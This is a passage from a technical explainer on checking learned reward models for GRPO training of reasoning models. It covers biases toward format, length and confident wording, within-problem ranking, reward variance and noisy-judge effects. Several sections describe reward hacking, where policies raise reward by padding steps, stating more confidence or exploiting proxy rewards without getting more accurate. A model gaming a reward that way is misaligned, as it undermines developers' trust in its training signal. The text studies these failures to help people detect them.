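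In the first version of their paper, Fanconi and colleagues correlated the R-AIRL reward with correctness and three format signals: the number of required tags, strict compliance with the tag format, and whether the answer was an integer. The values in brackets use a discounted reward, which gives more weight to later tokens.

| Policy | Correctness | Tag count | Strict format | Integer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
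| Llama3.1-8B | 0.27 (0.30) | 0.06 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.15 (0.21) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.33 (0.38) | 0.17 (0.33) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.28 (0.39) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 (0.22) | 0.04 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.08) | 0.09 (0.10) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.20) |

For Llama3.1-8B, the reward follows correctness much more closely than format. Of the format signals, whether the answer is an integer has the highest correlation with the reward (0.15), but it also correlates with correctness (0.36). After controlling for correctness, the partial correlation between the reward and integer answers is only 0.06, while the partial correlation between the reward and correctness is still 0.23 after controlling for integer answers.

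For Llama3.2-3B, strict format correlates with the reward almost as strongly as correctness does, and equally strongly when the reward is discounted. The correlation between format and correctness is 0.28, which explains little of format's correlation with the reward. The partial correlations with the reward are 0.27 for correctness and 0.22 for strict format, or 0.31 for both with discounting. Training on this reward would favour a well-formatted wrong trace about as much as a badly formatted right one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the integer signal correlates with the reward about as strongly as correctness does, but both correlations are weak.

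The paper's general claim that the reward follows correctness more than format therefore holds clearly for only two of the four policies. The matrices also leave out length, so they don't show whether the critic gave longer traces higher rewards.

### What the revision changed

The revised paper also reports correlations for its ablation of the critic's training data. The correlation with correctness was 0.18 without answer-agreement labels, 0.47 with them, and 0.54 when the negatives also included every type of corrupted trace. The correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with the full set of corruptions.

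The rise in the correlation with correctness adds little information beyond the AUROC values from the same ablation. If rewards are normally distributed, the reported AUROCs of 62% and 77% imply correlations of about 0.20 and 0.46, close to the measured values. The fall in the format correlation is new information and supports the view that the changes made the critic less dependent on style. But the policies also differed between runs, and if the later ones broke the format less often, the correlation would have fallen even if the critic penalized each violation equally in every run.

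### Corruption tests

Correct and incorrect traces from a policy usually differ in many ways at once, so even a partial correlation can mislead. A corruption test avoids this by taking a correct trace, introducing one error and scoring both versions. The arithmetic corruptions from R-AIRL's training would look like this in trace 1 of the bakery problem:

- Flipping an operator turns "3 × 12 = 36" into "3 + 12 = 36".
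- Altering a number turns it into "3 × 12 = 38".
- Swapping the final answer with an earlier result gives 36 as the answer instead of 16.

All three leave the layout, tags and length almost unchanged, so a reward that responds only to those features would score both versions about the same. A simple summary is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, which would be 50% under guessing.

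Inserting errors into a solution must not change its style. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert plausible errors into the middle of correct solutions. They reviewed 200 of the corrupted solutions by hand and found that the tone and formatting matched the original in 98%.

R-AIRL's critic trained on these corruptions, so a good result on them might not carry over to the policy's own mistakes. A critic could detect that "3 + 12 = 36" is false without using the problem. Trace 4 makes a more natural mistake, since its equation "3 + 12 = 15" is true but irrelevant. A stronger test would use a kind of corruption left out of training. Training on more varied errors may also help. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses seven kinds of flawed trace in similar proportions, including wordy traces with no content, which are on average more than four times as long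 as the others. A reward model trained on these negatives should be less likely to treat length as a sign of quality.

### Edits that leave the answer right

The opposite test changes a solution's style but not its correctness, so any large change in the score is a fault in the reward. Shihab and colleagues applied three such edits to 4,687 correct and incorrect solutions. They added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". For each PRM, they measured how far the correlation with correctness fell and how many scores rose by more than 10%.

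Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd most. Its correlation with correctness fell from 0.381 to 0.229, and 32.8% of its scores rose by more than 10%. Some of the fall may be justified, because annotators who checked a sample of 500 edited solutions found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones. Adding steps damaged the reasoning less often (3.6%), but it raised 47.6% of the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than 10%.

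The effect of extra steps is easy to calculate when a trace's reward is the average of its step scores. Adding m steps with average score b to k steps with average score a changes the reward by

m / (k + m) × (b − a)

If a trace has four steps averaging 0.6, adding four harmless restatements that each score 0.9 would raise its average reward to 0.75. R-AIRL's dense reward has the same weakness if restatements score well. Padding can raise the sparse reward only by changing the score at the end of the trace.

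*Reward Under Attack* (2026) is more favourable on style, finding that edits that preserved the meaning barely changed the scores of a Qwen PRM and a Skywork PRM. But the Qwen PRM failed to penalize solutions that belonged to a different question. The Skywork PRM was better at penalizing these but worse at detecting invented reasoning. A reward that ignores style may therefore still miss errors in logic.

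### Finding the error within a trace

A critic that scores every token should also show where a trace goes wrong. In the revised paper, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K traces from Qwen2.5-7B, changed one operator or number in the reasoning and left the final answer alone. With r_t for the reward at token t, they calculated each drop as

Δ_t = max(0, r_(t−1) − r_t)

and took the token with the largest drop as the critic's estimate of the error's position. If five successive rewards are 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, −0.4 and −0.6, the largest drop is 1.7, at the fourth token. Hit@1 is the share of traces in which the estimate falls within one token of the actual change, and Hit@7 allows seven tokens either way. Chance levels are in brackets.

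| Critic | Dense, Hit@1 | Dense, Hit@7 | Interval, Hit@7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The highest hit rate, 86.1%, comes from an interval critic, which scores only every 15 tokens. This coarse spacing raises the hit rate expected by chance to 56%. The dense Llama3.1-8B critic's Hit@1 of 65.8% is stronger evidence, because chance would give only 12.1%.

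These traces end in the right answer, so their correctness label is still 1, and the critic has to detect an error that the label doesn't reflect. It probably learned to do this from the corrupted expert traces, since answer agreement alone would count them as good. But this test again uses the kinds of error used in training.

Fanconi and colleagues give individual examples of how the reward responds to natural mistakes. In one, it drops sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4", which they identify as the first error. The arithmetic in that step is correct, so the policy must have set up the wrong calculation. This suggests that the critic can detect errors other than false equations, though a few examples can't show how often it does.

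### Length bias

Length is the best-documented surface bias in reward models. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened solution steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them. The process reward model (PRM) consistently scored the longer versions higher.

A developer can try to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each reward as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average reward of responses with similar lengths and subtract it:

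corrected reward = reward − average reward at that length

The main version of the method estimates the average reward at each length with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives nearby points more weight. Across 33 reward models for human preferences, it reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points.

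This correction assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. That is often false for reasoning traces, because the policy fails more often on harder problems, which also tend to need longer solutions. Suppose short traces are right 80% of the time and long ones 40% of the time, and a calibrated reward gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The correction would reduce every reward to zero and remove a real difference in quality.

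Zheng and colleagues found that corrections of this type made a PRM worse at choosing answers. The PRM picked the best of 16 Llama-3-70B solutions to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy was 44.8% without a correction, 40.4% after subtracting a local average and 39.0% with locally weighted regression. Their own method trains a second network to predict the part of the score that correlates with length, and trains the PRM to depend less on length while still predicting correctness. It raised accuracy to 49.2% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens. A developer should therefore check how length relates to correctness before subtracting its effect, and then measure AUROC again.

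### Confident wording

Reward models can also give higher rewards to answers that express more confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether annotators had chosen or rejected the answer. A policy trained on such a reward can increase its reward by expressing more confidence without becoming more accurate.

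Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. One fine-tunes the reward model to give higher scores when chosen answers are stated with high confidence and rejected answers with low confidence. With Llama3-8B on GSM8K, this cut the ECE of the policy's stated confidence by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with training on the same prompts with the original reward model.

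The other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as r̂, and calculates

reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − running average of r̂) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence now adds to the reward when an answer scores above average and subtracts from it when the answer scores below average. But the reward model still decides which answers are good. If it overrates a tidy wrong answer, the formula gives the policy an extra reward for being confident about it.

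### When a right answer follows unsound reasoning

The correlations above all use a correctness label that depends only on the final answer. A trace can reach the right answer by guessing or through mistakes that cancel out, or its reasoning may have had no effect on the answer. A reward that penalized such traces would correlate less with this label, even though it measured the quality of the reasoning more accurately.

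How often a right answer comes with invalid reasoning depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a strong language model to check both answers and reasoning, and found that such cases were extremely rare on MATH500. They were common when models had to judge which of two responses was better, with rates of 26% to 44% for three of the models. Guessing rarely produces the right answer to an open mathematics problem, but it works half the time when there are two options. MMLU-Pro has up to ten. If a policy reasons soundly to the right answer on half the questions and guesses among ten options on the rest, about one in eleven of its correct traces will be correct by luck. With four options, it would be one in five.

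Training on final answers also doesn't ensure that the policy uses its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, such as puzzles and matrix manipulation, with a checker's reward. They measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training:

- Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A value near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning.
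- Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning points to an answer without the question. A second model predicts the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it, after the researchers have removed any statement of the answer. The reasoning is sufficient if the two predictions agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar accuracy. These results show that accuracy can rise while the written reasoning becomes less relevant to the answer. They don't give a rate of unsound reasoning, because neither measure tests whether individual steps are valid.

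A developer who wants to reward sound reasoning therefore needs a second label that records whether the reasoning is sound. People, or a strong model with access to reference solutions, can grade the reasoning in a sample of traces with correct final answers, and the developer can then compare the rewards of the sound and unsound traces. If the two groups have the same reward distribution, GRPO will reinforce lucky guesses as strongly as valid solutions.

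## Separation within each problem and the speed of learning

GRPO compares each trace only with other traces for the same problem. Most published AUROCs and correlations also compare traces across problems, so a reward can score well on them because of comparisons that GRPO doesn't use.

### What the update ignores

As in the bakery example, the advantages stay the same if we add a constant to all of a problem's rewards or multiply them by a positive number. The constant and the multiplier can differ from problem to problem, so a reward model can score answers far too high on one problem and far too low on the next without affecting the update.

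Such shifts occur in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training conversational models in a live product, reports that longer conversations received systematically lower rewards. Selecting the prompts with the lowest average reward, in order to find hard ones, over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. These shifts would cancel in GRPO.

If the reward model scores every token, a constant added to each score cancels only when the method averages the scores, as the revised R-AIRL does. If the method summed them, adding 0.1 to every token's score would add 10 more points to a 200-token trace than to a 100-token one.

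Nonlinear changes to the reward don't cancel. Suppose a critic gives three traces probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. The table shows the advantages if the reward is the probability, the log odds (as in R-AIRL), or the log odds clipped between −1 and +1.

| Reward | Trace at 0.99 | Trace at 0.90 | Trace at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.91 | +0.49 | −1.39 |
| Log odds | +1.24 | −0.04 | −1.21 |
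| Clipped log odds | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

All three rewards come from the same critic, but the middle trace gets a clear push upwards under one, almost no push under another, and as large a push as the best trace under the third. A developer should therefore run the within-problem checks on the reward in the form that training will use.

### A reward that has learned difficulty

In this invented example, the policy writes four traces for each of two problems. It usually solves the first and usually fails the second.

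| Problem | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 0.90 | +1.18 |
| Easy | yes | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| Easy | yes | 0.70 | −1.52 |
| Easy | no | 0.85 | +0.51 |
| Hard | yes | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Hard | no | 0.10 | −1.52 |
| Hard | no | 0.25 | +0.51 |
| Hard | no | 0.30 | +1.18 |

The pooled checks make this reward look reasonably good. With two bins, the high scores average 0.81 with a success rate of 0.75, and the low scores average 0.21 with a success rate of 0.25, so ECE is only 0.05. A correct trace outscores an incorrect one in 11 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.69. The correlation between reward and correctness is 0.45, higher than any in the October 2025 R-AIRL matrices.

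Within each problem, a correct trace outscores an incorrect one in only one of three pairs, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.33. The within-problem correlation between reward and correctness is −0.20, calculated after subtracting each problem's averages from its rewards and correctness labels.

The wrong trace for the easy problem gets an advantage of +0.51, and the largest advantage on the hard problem also goes to a wrong trace. Correct traces have an average advantage of −0.17 on both problems. The reward separates the easy problem from the hard one, but not correct traces from wrong ones. Each score on the hard problem is 0.60 lower than a corresponding score on the easy one, and GRPO removes this difference.

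The within-problem correlation also determines how strongly the update favours correct traces. If c is the correlation between reward and correctness in one group, and p is the share of its traces that are correct, then

average advantage of correct traces = c × √((1 − p) / p)

On the easy problem, c is −0.29 and p is 0.75, so the average advantage of correct traces is −0.17. A checker has c = 1, so a learned reward with c = 0.3 gives correct traces 30% of the average advantage a checker would. The advantages have the same spread in both cases, so most of the learned reward's update depends on something other than correctness.

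### How pooling hides weak ranking

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC by whether the two traces in each pair belong to the same problem:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, 6 of the 16 pairs do, and the reward ranks 9 of the other 10 correctly. The pooled value is therefore 0.375 × 0.33 + 0.625 × 0.90 = 0.69.

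λ shrinks as the number of problems grows. If a developer tested 250 copies of each problem, pooled AUROC would still be 0.69, but only 0.15% of the pairs would come from the same problem. Perfect ranking within every problem would raise pooled AUROC by only 0.001 if the comparisons between problems stayed the same. With one trace per problem, λ is zero, and AUROC does not measure ranking within problems.

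A score that depends only on the problem always has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, because all its comparisons are ties, but its pooled AUROC can be high. Bulut predicted the success of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.873. A pooled value in the 0.8s is therefore weak evidence that a reward can detect mistakes.

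Several studies from 2026 measured both kinds of AUROC. Bulut tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, on the first few tokens of each trace. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested measures of how certain a model was of the tokens in its reasoning. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tested predictors of whether an AI agent would fail its task, and *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* did the same on coding problems.

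| Study | Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Probe after four tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* | Logit gap, a certainty measure | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* | Failure predictors | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* | Failure predictors | 0.62–0.63 | 0.60–0.61 |

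None of these scores is a learned reward for GRPO, and some were computed from very little of the trace. Four tokens in, there may be no mistake to detect yet, while a reward model that reads the finished trace can check the whole solution. But the problem isn't limited to early predictions. With the certainty measures, pairs from different questions were easier to rank than pairs from the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the pairs on average.

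The coding runs came from several models of different ability, which may explain why the coding result appears to be an exception. Knowing only which model produced a run gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.72, and adding the predictor's score did not help identify the failed runs. Within-problem AUROC is therefore better measured on traces from one policy, since all the traces in a GRPO group come from the same policy.

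The calculation needs only the scored and labeled traces that the developer already has. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) calculates AUROC separately for each problem with at least one correct and one incorrect trace, then averages over those problems. It uses this average instead of the pooled value because weighted voting also compares only traces for the same problem. The AUROC for any single problem is very noisy, so the average needs many problems. For example, with four traces split three to one and no tied scores, a problem's AUROC can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

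Reranking results also say something about ranking within problems. From the formula that Dorner and colleagues derived for choosing the better of two traces, the gain over a random choice is

gain = d × (within-problem AUROC − 0.5)

where d is how often two traces for the same problem differ in correctness. Averaged over many problems, this gives more weight to the problems with mixed results. For Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the sparse critic that Fanconi and colleagues trained had a pooled AUROC of 68.7% and gained 2.8 points. The within-problem AUROC would match the pooled one only if d were 15%. If d were 30%, which seems at least as plausible for a policy that solves fewer than half of the problems, the within-problem AUROC would be about 59%.

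### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Ranking affects whether the update moves towards correct traces. How fast the policy moves depends on how far apart the rewards are, which AUROC does not measure. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the traces the policy might generate for one problem. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled traces.

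They prove a lower bound on how long learning takes. Let V be the average reward variance over the training problems, measured for the policy before training. The time until the average reward on a problem has risen by a chosen amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

The bound applies both to the learned reward used in training and to the true reward it is meant to stand for. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The constant depends on the size of the rise, the length of the traces, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

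The bound comes from the softmax function, which a language model uses to turn scores into token probabilities. With softmax, the gradient of the average reward shrinks as the reward variance shrinks. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient can't grow back quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink too. Their proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but real training estimates each gradient from a few traces. Because the result is a lower bound on learning time, low variance guarantees slow learning, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

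A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine the variance of its rewards. A model can rank every pair of traces correctly but give them rewards so close together that learning takes arbitrarily long. Another can give a high reward to one excellent trace and rank all the others backwards, which gets almost every pair wrong. Training on its rewards can still quickly lead the policy to write the excellent trace, if the policy already writes it occasionally. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable score for every possible output.

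The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose one reward model for the bakery problem gives a high reward only to a correct solution with full working, and another only to a correct one-line solution. A policy that almost never writes one-line solutions would learn from the first but get nearly constant rewards from the second. A policy that almost always writes one-line solutions would learn better from the second. Razin and colleagues' proof uses a pair of rewards like this, and it implies that no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

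### How well variance predicted learning

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had ranked. Across the five reward models, the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy ranged from 0% to 100%.

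The sixth reward model was ArmoRM's own reward, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. It still ranked every pair correctly, but its average variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. All six used the same overall scale. Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with each reward and measured how much the true reward had risen after one epoch.

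The first row below shows each property's correlation with that rise. The other rows show repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B. On-policy accuracy is how often a reward model correctly ranks a pair of the policy's own responses. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's responses and the dataset's.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
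|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of the rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning before training | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The Pythia-2.8B result comes from only six reward models, and the perfectly accurate one strongly influences it. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy rose together, from 0.314 and 58.7% to 0.630 and 66.0%, so those models can't show which of the two mattered. In the repeat experiments, variance alone was a much weaker predictor. The combined measure did better than either variance or on-policy accuracy in all five experiments, though only slightly in the last. This supports checking both variance and on-policy accuracy.

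During the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. The policy also tended to change less for a given rise in true reward when the reward model was more accurate.

A second set of experiments compared four public reward models on several policies. The table shows how much the true reward rose with two training methods, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

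| Policy and method | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

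With RLOO, a different reward model performed best for each policy, though the top two were nearly tied for Pythia-1B. Tulu was best for Llama-3.2-1B despite scoring 74.5 on RewardBench, well below the two GRM models at 88.4 and 90.9. With GRPO, the four results for Llama-3.2-1B were too close to rank.

RM-Gemma had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for all three policies. In all six rows, it produced the largest rise in its own reward but never the largest rise in the true reward. High variance helped the policy learn to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, but those outputs did not always score highly on the true reward.

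These experiments concern preferences between responses, not reasoning with right and wrong answers, and the main ones used RLOO. Whether the results carry over to a reasoning reward in GRPO depends largely on GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Reward variance can be low for two reasons, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation corrects only one of them. The first is scale, since a reward model may distinguish between the policy's traces but give them very similar scores. The division cancels any factor shared by all the rewards for a problem, so it would largely restore the perfectly accurate reward that Razin and colleagues multiplied by 0.001. Pythia-2.8B learned slowly from that scaled reward with RLOO, but this is not evidence that it would learn slowly with GRPO.

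The second reason is that rewarded traces can be rare. Suppose a reward gives 1 to a kind of trace that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts, and 0 to everything else. A group of 16 traces contains such a trace only 1.6% of the time. In all other groups every reward is 0, so there is nothing to rescale.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a group is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct traces. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the variance, p(1 − p). The division therefore reduces the weight of a group with half its traces correct, relative to a group with 10% correct, from 2.8 times to 1.7 times. These factors leave out any difference between the two groups' gradients.

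Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small differences when rewards nearly tie. With eight traces and right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes little. The standard deviation of learned rewards has no such lower limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines a similar case, in which a model recommends lists of items and its reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. A hit on an item named by one person in 40 could receive the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run with another model and a control on length was stable, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

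*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) calculated that groups with nearly tied rewards could change which behaviour training favours. In its setting, the division would amplify the push from these groups so much that they would outweigh the rest. Its training runs left the division out, so this prediction is untested.

Small differences in reward are also more likely to be noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each reward as true quality plus random error with standard deviation s. If a trace is better than its group's average by Δ, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is

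Φ(Δ / (s × √(1 − 1/G)))

where G is the number of traces in the group. With 16 traces, the chance is 85% if Δ equals s, but only 54% if Δ is a tenth of s. The division doesn't alter these signs, but it makes the advantages as large in a group where quality barely differs as in one where it differs a lot. Razin and colleagues give a similar warning about multiplying all rewards by a constant to raise their variance, since this amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient as well.

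This matters in practice because some groups contain only correct traces or only incorrect ones. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 24,998 mathematics problems. Under most of the checkers tested, all eight solutions received the same reward in 65% of the groups. If the policy had been equally likely to solve every problem, that share would have been 9%. Much of the difference probably arises because some problems are much harder than others.

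With a checker, groups whose traces are all correct or all wrong affect the update only through any penalty for leaving the reference policy, but with a learned reward they nearly always affect it through their rewards too. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the squared advantages in every mixed group of G traces add up to G − 1. The same arithmetic applies to any standardized rewards that aren't all equal. If a developer replaced the checker in Xin's sample with a learned reward, about two thirds of the sample's total squared advantage would come from groups whose traces are all correct or all wrong. Some of this could be useful, for example if the reward favours sounder reasoning among correct traces. But within-problem AUROC uses only mixed groups, so it can't show what the reward favours in the others. The developer can check those groups separately by correlating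 their rewards with length and format, or by having people grade some of the reasoning.

### Choosing problems and counting the cost

A score that has learned only difficulty is useless as a GRPO reward, but it can help a developer choose training problems. According to *ThinkPrior*, a checker will find both correct and incorrect traces in a group of eight with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. This probability is 99% at p = 0.5 and 57% at p = 0.1.

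*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to speed up training with a checker. Before the policy wrote anything, a small predictor estimated its success rate on each problem. Out of every 24 candidate problems, the policy trained on the six with estimates closest to 0.5 and two chosen at random. For the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy on MATH problems by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with ordinary GRPO. The gains were modest, and doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them.

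*CharacterFlywheel* had no checker, so it chose prompts with high reward variance, on the grounds that response quality varies more on difficult prompts. This method avoids comparing average rewards across prompts, but it could select prompts on which the reward model is merely noisy. It is therefore safer when the developer has already tested how well the reward ranks responses to the same prompt.

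The speed of learning also depends on how much computation each update takes. Singh and colleagues tested a step-by-step reward that estimated the chance of success at five points in each trace by sampling four continuations from each point. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. But the continuations took up 91% of the generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed only 50 updates instead of 584, and accuracy ended 14.3 points lower. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points lower. A learned reward model avoids most of this extra computation because it scores the trace without generating continuations.

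## When wrong rewards slow learning and when they reverse it

Mistakes in a reward can slow training down, or they can make the policy worse. To work out which to expect, it helps to treat the reward as a yes/no judge that gives 1 to the traces it accepts and 0 to the rest. The difference between the judge's true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct traces it accepts) and its false positive rate (FPR, the same share for incorrect traces) is the Youden index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950:

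J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a judge that ignores correctness has J = 0.

### Why the signal scales with J

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the judge's errors depend only on whether a trace is correct. Correct traces earn TPR on average and incorrect ones earn FPR, so the average reward in a large group is FPR + pJ. Subtracting this average gives

correct traces: TPR − (FPR + pJ) = (1 − p)J

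incorrect traces: FPR − (FPR + pJ) = −pJ

The false positive rate cancels because it adds the same constant to every trace's expected reward. The gap in average reward between correct and incorrect traces is J, compared with 1 for a checker. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of correct traces and 30% of incorrect ones has J = 0.5. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the average reward is 0.55. Correct traces average 0.25 above it and incorrect ones 0.25 below, half the distances a checker would give.

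Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, note that this scaling is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If q = FPR + pJ is the share of accepted traces, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the gap in advantage becomes J/σ. For the judge in the example, the gap is about 1.0 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.1. A checker's gap is 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.1, so the judge loses half of the signal when p = 0.5 and more than two thirds when p = 0.1.

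### From learning to collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into a model of training. They group the traces for a problem into modes, which are recurring ways of solving it, some correct and some incorrect. For small updates, the success rate changes at the speed

dp/dt = η × C × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and C is a positive number that depends on how the probability is spread over the modes. Every factor except J is positive when p lies between 0 and 1, so J alone sets the direction. If J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, it stays where it is, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. A lower positive J slows learning but leads to the same endpoint, which is the "rate" of the title as opposed to the "fate". The model also predicts a loss of variety, as the correct mode that was most common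 at the start crowds out the others.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They randomly flipped unit test results, trained for 1,410 steps with eight traces per problem, and repeated each setting five times.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate (1 − TPR) | Solved after training |
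|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed the policy. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy rewards would eventually reach the same accuracy as training with the clean one.

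The two runs with J = 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues' explanation seems to be backwards. Their model predicts that a judge with no false negatives learns faster late in training, yet that judge did worse. The formula for σ explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, that judge accepts 74% of traces because it has many false positives, and J/σ is 0.68. A judge with many false negatives accepts only 4%, and J/σ is 1.56. When the policy still fails most of the time, false positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do at the same J.

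When training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, random reward errors affect the final success rate as well as the speed of learning. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that these errors lower the success rate at which training settles. For a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, with a strong penalty (a coefficient of 1), their formula gives a final success rate of 68% with a checker and 40% with the judge from the first example. With a coefficient of 0.001, both rates are close to 100%.

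### J for a reward with many values

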